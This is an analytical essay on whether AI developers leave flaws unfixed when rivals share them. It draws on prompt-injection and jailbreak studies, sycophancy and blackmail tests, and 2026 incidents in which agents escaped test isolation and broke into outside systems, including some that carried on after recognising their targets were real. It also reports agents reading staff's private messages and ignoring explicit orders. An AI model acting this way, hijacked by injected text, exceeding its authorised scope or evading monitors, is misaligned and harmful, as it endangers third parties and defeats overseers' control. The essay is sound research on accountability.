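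There is also no sign that the argument about rivals' models got the controls lifted. Lutnick didn't mention those models when he partly restored Mythos 5 or when he withdrew the controls altogether. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he cited "significant progress" in the talks, suitable safeguards and Anthropic's promise to cooperate on future releases for the partial restoration. When he withdrew the controls, he referred to the risk of diversion that the models "now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

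On one point, the case clearly counts against the claim that a shared flaw licenses deployment, because it shows that a government can punish a single developer even when everyone knows that others are no better. The evidence on reputation slightly supports the claim. Anthropic wanted to keep selling Fable, cited its rivals' models as a reason, and repaired the model only after the government stepped in. But it also considered the jailbreak trivial, and a developer that thinks a flaw is trivial may leave it alone whether or not its rivals have it. The government also acted so soon after the release that customers and investors had no time to react.

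Other developers have now seen that a reported jailbreak can get a model taken off the market the same night. Kessler told Congress that companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't share new models with the government first. This may make developers more careful before a release, but it may also make them more secretive, as Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in Nolan's report. A developer that finds a similar jailbreak in its own model has reason to fix it quietly, or to say nothing, rather than tell officials.

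## Have the flaws found in every model been fixed or accepted?

When the US government forced Fable 5 off the market, Anthropic blocked the jailbreak in less than three weeks. Developers rarely face such an order over a flaw their rivals share, so their behavior without one better shows the pressure they normally feel. Their record is mixed. Some have made certain jailbreaks much harder to find. Some have also reduced prompt injection but keep selling products they know attackers can hijack.

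### Why prompt injection is hard to fix

Prompt injection is most dangerous in an *agent*, an AI system that acts for its user, for instance by reading email, filling in forms or sending money. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In the post, David C, a technical director at the centre, explains why the flaw may never go away.

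In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form on a website and the database carries them out. A website can prevent this with parameterised queries, which make the database treat whatever a visitor types as data, not commands. A language model has no such division, because it receives the developer's instructions and any outside text as one sequence and predicts what comes next. If a recruiter asks a model to score a CV that contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate, the model may follow it.

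Developers can train a model to prioritize instructions, mark outside text as data, or try to detect attacks. David C sees all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the technology lacks. They reduce the chance that an attack succeeds but can't eliminate it.

In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan partly blame developers for the problem. They describe models' overconfidence and eagerness to please as training choices, and models' failure to stop when something seems odd as an engineering deficiency. But they think real resistance to prompt injection requires fundamental scientific advances, and they don't know whether a model that receives commands and untrusted text through the same channel can be made immune.

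A developer can also work hard on the problem and gain little. Developers usually harden an agent by collecting successful attacks and training the agent to resist them. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers ran two automated attack tools against the same small model. One tool found 7,132 successful attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each collection, then tried new attacks on both copies.

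The larger collection produced the weaker defence. At worst, attackers hijacked that copy in 19 of 40 tasks and the other in 11. The larger collection did worse in three of the four setups the researchers tried, probably because the tools kept rewording a few tricks. When the researchers rewarded a tool for finding new techniques and trained agents to check each action against the user's request, persistent attackers succeeded in no more than 10% of tasks.

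The models and the test were small, but the result suggests that a flaw can persist even when developers haven't neglected it. Prompt injection could have lasted this long even if every developer had felt strong pressure to fix it.

### Selling agents with a known flaw

The flaw remains because it is hard to fix, but that doesn't explain why developers release products that expose customers to it. In October 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an agent that can click and type for the user, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says prompt injection attacks are a serious threat for AI browsers*. Two months later, OpenAI conceded in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

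OpenAI was still working on the flaw and had trained a model to attack the Atlas agent. The attacker proposes an injection, tests it in a simulation that shows how the agent would reason and act, and revises it before trying it for real. In one case, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead. OpenAI used such attacks to train a more resistant agent, which it had already released to all Atlas users.

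OpenAI also advised users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible, check its confirmation requests carefully, and avoid broad instructions. It compared prompt injection to the scams that people fall for online. The Decoder objected that the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, or at least suggests that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

OpenAI's excuse was therefore based on the nature of the problem, not on its rivals' products. The claim that shared knowledge of a flaw licenses continued deployment would have stronger support if developers justified releases by pointing out that competitors had the same flaw.

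Anthropic came a little closer to that when it published test results at the launch of a new version of its Claude browser extension. The results give the percentage of attacks that succeeded when an automated attacker had 100 attempts in each environment.

| Model | No added safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8 | 10.8 | 1.9 |
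| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 1.4 |

The improved safeguards cut the attacks' success rate by at least 80% for every model, while the old ones had barely helped Opus 4.5. Anthropic had found a way to protect models it had already built, so some of the earlier risk was avoidable. Anthropic also wrote that even a 1% success rate is a meaningful risk and that no browser agent is immune. With the second remark it presented the flaw as common to the industry, but it published that remark beside figures showing customers how often its own product failed.

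Developers could have limited the harm without solving the underlying problem. David C recommends conventional software controls on what an agent can do. Under a simple rule David C describes, from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, a model that reads text from somebody should keep only the privileges that person has. An agent that reads a stranger's email could then summarise it but not forward the user's files. David C suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

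Such limits would remove much of what customers buy an agent for. A travel-booking agent that can't pay for anything after reading an airline's website isn't very useful. If only one developer imposed these limits, its product would be safer but do less than its rivals', so it might refuse even if their having the same flaw did nothing to protect its reputation. Releasing these agents suggests that developers accept the risk, but it doesn't show that they accept it because others share it.

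### Have developers come to see the flaw as normal?

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, thinks that companies have gradually become less cautious. In the essay that Willison discusses, he argues that they treat a model's output as reliable and let it trigger consequential actions, even though the model may ignore instructions, particularly when an attacker is involved. He says that because nothing usually goes wrong, companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for security, and then relax further or stop having a human check the agent's work.

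Schneier was harsher in August 2025, saying that no agent was secure against these attacks and that most people developing the technology were "just pretending" the problem wasn't there (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI and Anthropic both openly discussed the flaw a few months later, so "pretending" doesn't describe them at that point. It may better describe the many companies that build agents on top of their models.

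Rehberger's argument explains why agents have gained more access while the flaw remains, but developers can become complacent without rivals who share the flaw. If complacency keeps the flaw in place, a damaging attack should prompt developers to act even if every model remains equally vulnerable, whereas if the license claim is right, one developer fixing the flaw should be enough to make the others act, because they would then stand out for still having it.

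### Attacks succeed less often, at least against some models

A large public contest showed that the flaw is widespread and that vulnerability varies considerably between developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for a share of $40,000 by making about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful with no sign of it in the agent's final answer. In one scenario, a marketing email contained hidden instructions to mark a warning about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary of urgent messages.

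Contestants successfully attacked every model, but only 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers, which suggests that the models share a weakness and that the testers hadn't grouped different faults together. Contestants could see the whole conversation before they attacked, so real attackers would probably do worse. Contestants chose their own targets, and the models did not all run with the same settings, so small differences between models mean little.

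OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped to design the scenarios. Afterwards the organisers gave each partner the attacks on its own models. If having the same flaw as their competitors removed the pressure to fix it, developers would have had little reason to help outsiders find more examples.

How safe a model looks depends on how many attempts a test gives the attacker. The Decoder reports that in a benchmark by Gray Swan, the security company that also ran the contest, a single very strong attack against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Attacks on rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 succeeded up to 92% of the time.

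If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The actual rate was 63%, so Opus 4.5 must have resisted some attacks far more consistently than others. A company that knew on which tasks the agent was most vulnerable could avoid using it for them.

*Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a group that publishes security guidance, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026. Anthropic released Opus 5 the following month. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, the biggest security flaw*, no attack on its browser agent succeeded in Anthropic's tests, which covered 129 scenarios. In a more general Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus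 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

The browser result comes from Anthropic and covers only the attacks it tried, so it doesn't prove that the agent is immune. But the substantial fall in the Gray Swan test would be hard to explain if developers had simply accepted the flaw. Anthropic's models were already among the most resistant, and it kept improving them. It seems to have been trying to sell a better product, not just to be no worse than its rivals.

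Anthropic's progress is much weaker evidence of progress by the other developers. A spring 2026 comparison by VentureBeat found that Anthropic published prompt-injection results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI published one score for GPT-5.5, covering known attacks on its connections to other services, and Google published no such results for its Gemini 3 models. Meta offered a test with 97 tasks. A bank choosing between these developers couldn't compare them from their own documents, so a weak model can more easily go unnoticed.

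### Jailbreaks take more effort than they did

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. But jailbreaks for some systems had become much harder to find. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that got one model to answer requests about biological weapons. An expert needed more than seven hours, and had to invent a new attack, to do the same with another leading model released six months later.

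The improvement was uneven, and some recent models still failed against basic jailbreaks that anyone could find. UK AISI, where Xander Davies works, likewise attributes stronger safeguards mainly to developers' effort. In its data, a model's capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack.

This makes difficulty a weaker excuse for jailbreaks than for prompt injection. If effort determines how well a model resists attack, then when a basic jailbreak works on a model, that probably reflects its developer's priorities. Difficulty still matters. AISI notes that requests with few legitimate uses are easier to block. A filter for biological weapons inconveniences fewer people than one for hacking, since security staff ask many of the same questions as attackers.

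Cyber safeguards seem to have remained weaker. The Decoder reports that when AISI tested GPT-5.5 in 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version, and the model was released to the public without that verification.

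The next model, GPT-5.6, had similar problems. According to OpenAI's account, relayed by the security company Penligent, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the model's release, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

FAR.AI, by contrast, found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. The results are compatible because FAR.AI used an automated toolkit to imitate an attacker who makes little effort, while AISI used experts. OpenAI had made its model hard for a casual attacker to jailbreak but had not secured it against a skilled one.

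### Flaws that need no attacker

Some shared flaws appear even when nobody is trying to get past a safeguard. In June 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models in simulated offices and found that models from several developers would resort to blackmail. Models also tend to tell users what they want to hear, a flaw known as *sycophancy*.

Sycophancy should be easier to train away than prompt injection, because no attacker is looking for new ways to cause it. Yet approving of users' preferences was one of the few traits that had grown stronger in the analysis of 50 published traits. One likely reason is that users enjoy it. A developer that makes its model less flattering may lose customers, so sycophancy could persist even if it were easy to fix and nobody cared how rivals' models behaved.

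A related failure is to play along with a user who needs help. *The Oldest Failure Mode in Chatbot Safety Still Isn't Fixed*, from the small research lab Telos, describes a May 2026 test in which a user begins a harmful roleplay and gradually shows signs of real distress. Telos ran the conversation ten times with each of 12 models from five developers and scored them on a scale where 1 meant that none of the failures it was looking for had occurred.

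Anthropic's four models scored between 0.956 and 1. No other developer's model scored above 0.669, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.065, mostly because it went along with the roleplay even as the warning signs grew. Telos concludes that a fix exists and that most developers haven't adopted it.

We would expect this pattern if the license claim were true, but the evidence is limited. The test covers only one kind of conversation, and Telos had yet to publish its full method. Some of the rival models were also much older than Anthropic's latest, so their results may reflect what their developers had achieved a year earlier. A rival can't copy a fix just by observing that Claude behaves better. It would need to know how Anthropic trained the model, or find its own method.

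### Did developers fix distinctive flaws faster?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. In January 2026 xAI restricted its chatbot Grok after users had produced sexualized images of real people. The public associated each problem with one company. The government likewise singled out Anthropic over the Fable 5 jailbreak.

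| Flaw | Time to a remedy | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | Days | Restored an earlier version |
| Sexualized images from Grok | Weeks | Restricted a feature |
| Fable 5 jailbreak | 19 days after the government's order | Blocked one technique |
| Prompt injection | No complete remedy four years after it got its name | Added partial safeguards |

At first, this seems to strongly support the claim that developers fix the flaws that make their models stand out and tolerate the rest. The GPT-4o episode is especially suggestive because sycophancy was already common. OpenAI removed the excess that had made its model notorious and returned users to a version closer to what they were used to.

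But some remedies were easier than others. OpenAI could return to an earlier version and xAI could restrict a feature, so neither had to solve an open scientific problem. No earlier version of a language model is immune to prompt injection, so developers can't fix it by undoing their last change. They could withdraw their agents, but they would lose a whole line of products rather than one unpopular update.

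Comparing how long shared and distinctive flaws last can mislead. Suppose there are 20 flaws. Ten are easy and take any developer five days to fix, and ten are hard and take any developer 500 days. Hard flaws are more likely to turn up in every model, so eight of the hard ones are shared but only two of the easy ones. Shared flaws then last 401 days on average, almost four times as long as the 104 days for distinctive ones, even though no developer paid attention to its rivals.

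The real comparison is even weaker because it covers only a few famous cases. A distinctive flaw that a developer quietly left unfixed for a year would be less likely to appear in the table. The harms also differ in severity. Sexualized images of real people have identifiable victims who can complain, while someone whose agent leaked a file may never find out.

### Known remedies that developers haven't used

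A shared flaw that persisted despite a known, easy fix would be much better evidence for the license claim, because the difficulty of fixing it couldn't explain why it remained. SQL injection comes close. People first described the attack in the 1990s, and parameterised queries prevent it. Yet David C writes that when attacks peaked around 2010, few database-backed websites had dealt with the risk. It took a decade of break-ins and leaked data to bring about better defaults, after which the flaw became rare.

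Website owners may have been ignorant rather than indifferent, and many had old code that was expensive to change. But the case shows that a remedy can exist for years without spreading through an industry. It also suggests that behaviour eventually changed because of the harm, not because people discovered that others had the same flaw. David C fears that prompt injection will follow the same course, with a wave of breaches as companies build AI into most of their software.

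The nearest case among AI models comes from FAR.AI's leaderboard. Its testers jailbroke Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, and Grok 4.5 was also cheap to jailbreak. Some of the techniques that worked came from public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in about 15 minutes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that every weakness the testers found is of a known type, with a known defence that other developers already use. FAR.AI therefore considers weak safeguards a choice rather than a technical limit.

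The remedy was known, but it wasn't clearly easy to adopt. FAR.AI estimates that the strongest safeguards took more than a year of steady investment. A developer that copied them would avoid some of the research, but would still have to build and run the filters and put up with complaints when they block harmless requests.

It is also unclear whether shared blame allowed the weaker developers to wait. Their models were far easier to jailbreak than Anthropic's and OpenAI's, so buyers should have penalized them for being worse. Buyers may not have known about the difference, because each developer had described its safeguards in its own terms, usually by comparison with its previous models. A vague impression that all developers had the same flaw may therefore have protected the ones with the worst version of it. Or buyers may have known and not cared, since jailbreaks mostly harm other people.

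FAR.AI's comparison made the gap public in July 2026. If the developers of Grok and Gemini now catch up quickly in their next versions, they probably faced little pressure before because people didn't know about the gap. If they don't, even a flaw that makes a developer stand out may do it too little harm to prompt a fix.

A change in effort would be even more revealing. If a developer cut the staff or computing power it devoted to a repair after learning that its rivals had the same flaw, difficulty couldn't explain the cut, since the flaw would be no harder to fix than before. Developers don't publish staffing or computing figures for individual flaws. But OpenAI and Anthropic announced new defences against prompt injection long after everybody in the field knew that the flaw was common, which suggests that they hadn't reduced their effort, although they were also expanding the products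 that made the flaw dangerous.

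## Did the pressure fade when several developers' agents broke into outside systems in 2026?

In less than nine weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. These disclosures offer a better test of how developers react to learning that their rivals share a flaw, because a flaw that everyone has known about for years can't show that reaction.

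For the first nine days, the public knew of the problem only at OpenAI. If shared knowledge of a flaw licenses continued deployment, the pressure on OpenAI should have eased once its rivals disclosed the same problem, and the rivals should have had a milder reception than OpenAI.

### Who disclosed what, and when

The first report came from a victim, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes an intrusion that an autonomous agent carried out from start to finish. Hugging Face notified law enforcement without knowing whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet during a test. A lawsuit described in Xinhua's *California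 sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days.

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that on 23 July the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

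All three incidents involved tests by Irregular, an Israeli startup that several developers hire to assess their models. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but the test environment was online by mistake. Similar cases then emerged at OpenAI, Meta and Google.

| Developer | Made public | How it came out | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | Five days after Hugging Face reported the attack | Models got around their isolation |
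| Anthropic | 30 July | Six days after its own review found the break-ins | Irregular's test environment was online by mistake |
| OpenAI (second case) | 4 August | Six days after Irregular told it | The same mistake |
| Meta | About 5 August | Roughly a week after Irregular told it | The same mistake |
| Google | 18 September | About seven weeks after Irregular told it | The same mistake, according to Irregular |

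Irregular has said it told the relevant developers in late July, but according to Anthropic's dates, Anthropic warned Irregular first, on 27 July. Irregular notified OpenAI two days later.

### Did company in failure make it easier to confess?

OpenAI's admission made the other failures easier to find, and may also have made them easier to admit. The victims Anthropic contacted hadn't detected the break-ins, so those incidents might have stayed hidden if OpenAI had kept quiet. Anthropic also urged other developers to search their records.

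The dates partly fit the pattern in the study of car recalls, where one company's announcement soon prompts others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed cases within about a week of learning of them. OpenAI went first, but its disclosure was hardly voluntary, since Hugging Face had already reported the attack and was looking for who was responsible.

Google fits the pattern less well. By early August three developers had admitted to much the same thing, so Google could have joined them with little harm to itself. But it did not confirm until September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. It may have expected its case to stay private. On 7 August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular had declined to go into details when a reporter asked whether the problem had affected other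 clients. Irregular later said it had already told Google by then.

Outside evaluators have a reason to be discreet. Lawrence Chan told Axios that developers give them access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side." Sharing a contractor may therefore have helped Google stay silent, even though its rivals' admissions made silence less necessary.

According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI told state investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 of them public. Some incidents may have been easier to admit because other developers had similar failures, but most came out only through the investigation.

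### One flaw or one contractor?

Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that we learn something about what models can do if four developers independently lose control of them, but about how developers manage suppliers if one supplier misconfigures a test environment. Irregular says the break-ins all four companies disclosed were the same issue, though this cannot cover the Hugging Face attack, which happened in OpenAI's internal tests.

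A shared contractor, Irregular, complicates the test of the license claim because each developer could blame it without pointing at rivals. News coverage also turned towards Irregular, as in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The computer scientist Alan Woodward accused Irregular of wording its own report so that several break-ins sounded like one, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). But OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would keep working with Irregular, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*.

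The contractor's mistake also explains only how the models reached the internet, not what they did there. In all four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that possibility but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. A newer internal model stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the models had made his company's error worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, at least, both seem prone to pursuing a goal past the limits their developers intended.

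When Anthropic disclosed its incidents, it distinguished them from OpenAI's. It listed several ways in which they differed from the Hugging Face attack, and described its own as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developer intends. A company has reason to stress such differences if it wants to look better than its rivals, but little reason if it wants to blend in with them.

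A month later, Anthropic accepted more of the blame in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Alongside the operational failure, it named two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. By then the UK AI Security Institute had reported another incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test, and Anthropic could no longer attribute everything to a connection left open by accident because the testers had given the model internet access deliberately.

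### Did the later disclosers get off more lightly?

After the first disclosure, executives at other AI companies called on OpenAI to release more details, and journalists questioned its president, Greg Brockman, who said the company was still investigating (Fortune (2026)). OpenAI promised a technical report and brought in two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess what the models had done.

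Nine days later, the news already seemed repetitive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, began her account with "If that sounds familiar". Willison (2026) blogged "It happened again!" and called Anthropic's incidents less impressive than OpenAI's. When OpenAI disclosed its second case, Willison wrote "And another one" and created a tag for accidental cyberattacks. His tone suggests that the news had become less shocking, but he was still following and reporting each case.

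Officials treated the companies much less equally. In early August, days after Anthropic's disclosure, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything relating to the Hugging Face attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Pennsylvania's attorney general, one of the 15, announced the action in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September and sued it on 16 November. No state appears to have sued Anthropic, Meta or Google over their agents' break-ins.

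OpenAI's response to the lawsuit came close to the license claim. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI developers had found, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Anthropic had also cited its rivals in June, when the government made it withdraw Fable 5. But Pusateri wasn't arguing that the problem should be left alone. He also pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards and said that the company wanted safety standards for the entire industry, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

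Pressure on OpenAI therefore increased after its rivals came forward, the opposite of what the simplest version of the license claim predicts. The developers that disclosed later do seem to have had an easier time, but that may be because OpenAI's case was more serious, not because its failure protected them. OpenAI's models overcame a barrier instead of using a connection someone had left open, and they attacked in much greater numbers.

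Bonta also had reasons to pursue OpenAI that didn't apply to the others. He accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety practices and of running dangerous tests. In 2025 he approved its restructuring under a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). When he opened the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, he said he was also watching whether the wider AI industry complied with state law.

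Even the difference in severity is hard to measure. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself reported the roughly 80 incidents and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No investigator has published a similar count for Anthropic, Meta or Google. OpenAI may have the worst record, or officials may have examined it more closely.

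Anthropic and Google make a fairer comparison. Each had models that broke into three organisations' systems because of the same contractor's mistake, but Google disclosed its case seven weeks after Anthropic did. Neither appears to have faced a state lawsuit over it, so there is little sign that Google benefited from disclosing last. The headline of Constantin's article drew attention to the delay, which suggests that disclosing late can itself hurt a developer.

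It is also unclear how much the lawsuit could cost OpenAI. Bonta seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation he proves. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. But a court might count violations differently. Bonta also wants it to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

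### The pauses, and how they ended

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. It later paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. By 31 August it had restarted its internal and external cyber evaluations and most of the training, though some high-risk training environments still needed manual review.

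Before restarting, Anthropic built a monitor that blocks attempts to probe or escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to cut off internet access by default, check that it is off before every evaluation, tell the model what it may and may not touch, and watch its actions as they happen. These measures address the causes of the incidents, and Anthropic adopted them after it was widely known that OpenAI and Meta had the same problem.

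Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work as part of an effort that started in April. Because the effort started then, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs by early summer, the transfer can't count as evidence that the disclosures kept up the pressure. Anthropic concedes that the effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

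OpenAI paused training more than once. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause, according to Axios. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It did so even though the incident was contained, and only days after Google had become the fourth developer to admit to break-ins. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

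OpenAI set itself conditions for resuming. It blocked internet access from the training environments and had teams of agents try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses and escaped, and OpenAI fixed those weaknesses before restarting. OpenAI described the work in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October.

Outsiders have only partly checked the result. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this.

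OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. This is the strongest evidence against the license claim, since OpenAI held back a model over a kind of failure that its rivals had also disclosed. But OpenAI was already under investigation in California, and it may have feared the consequences for itself in particular if another of its agents exceeded its authorised scope.

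Other releases went ahead. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. These launches are weaker evidence for the license claim than they seem. The models in Anthropic's incidents ran without the safeguards used on its public models, and Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what the models did. A developer could therefore release a model with safeguards without ignoring the flaw.

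Customers don't appear to have left in large numbers. In late September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue close to $70 billion. Reports in August had put it above $40 billion. Even if these figures are right, they don't show that customers were indifferent to the attacks, since the growth may reflect better products. OpenAI also said that the July attack hadn't affected its customers' data, so they had little direct reason to leave. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, a security executive warns that a company remains accountable for an agent because it chose the system and decided what authority to give it.

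### Pressure on all developers at once

People inside the industry responded to the failures by asking for rules that would cover everyone. Employees of all four companies that had disclosed break-ins signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for an international framework to slow AI development, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause development in June, before any of the incidents became public, so they were not the only reason for the petition. Because the petition asks little of a developer acting alone, a company can sincerely support it and still carry on as before until governments act.

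Members of Congress from both parties introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to stop, limit or suspend their models. Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors, cited the recent break-ins when he urged Congress to pass it this year. The legislators responded to failures at several companies by proposing a duty for all of them.

An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection and competition law, is also investigating the industry as a whole. Axios reported that the inquiry was under way before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so it didn't start in response to the discovery that the flaw was shared. The disclosures may still have given the FTC more to investigate.

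On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it. All four developers that had disclosed break-ins accepted the same terms, regardless of what their agents had done. The accord penalises nobody, though the auditors' findings could show which developer had the weakest controls if they became public.

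### The failures continued

In October, agents in an experiment run by another company, Trajectory Labs, probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a mathematics test for AI. Trajectory Labs had set them an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to give up, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026). Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, although Epoch couldn't confirm this. About 40 agents took part, and a decoy that Epoch set up to observe them received more than 36,000 requests in three hours. Because the instructions encouraged persistence, the episode is weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use, but it does show that the summer's disclosures hadn't led every tester to keep agents away from real systems.

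By late November, people were reporting related behaviour in agents that companies had given their staff. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that Meta employees complained that the company's Muse agent had read their private messages on the encrypted app Signal. At the security company NewCore, two agents from xAI made 31 attempts in five days to get into apps on employees' accounts, though none succeeded. One agent's owner had told it four times not to act on its own.

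These failures were milder than the attack on Hugging Face, but they happened outside security tests, where nobody had asked the agents to hack anything. A Meta spokesman called the Muse cases "isolated incidents". Signal blocked screenshots in its app to make it harder for agents to read messages. Its president, Meredith Whittaker, described this remedy as incomplete because agents might still find the messages elsewhere on a user's device.

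## What can keep a flaw costly when every developer has it?

Because no court can enforce the White House accord, the pressure on developers to fix a shared flaw has to come from elsewhere. Courts can award damages, regulators can set limits, testers can publish results that name each developer, and a coordinator can set the same repair date for every developer.

### "Everybody does it" as a legal defence

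A company sued for negligence can argue that it took the same precautions as its competitors. American courts often consider an industry's customs when deciding how much care a company owed. But Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues point out in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that custom does not override reasonable practice.

Their example is the 1932 ruling in the T.J. Hooper case, in which a tugboat sailed without a working radio receiver and lost cargo. Going without a receiver was common practice, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo.

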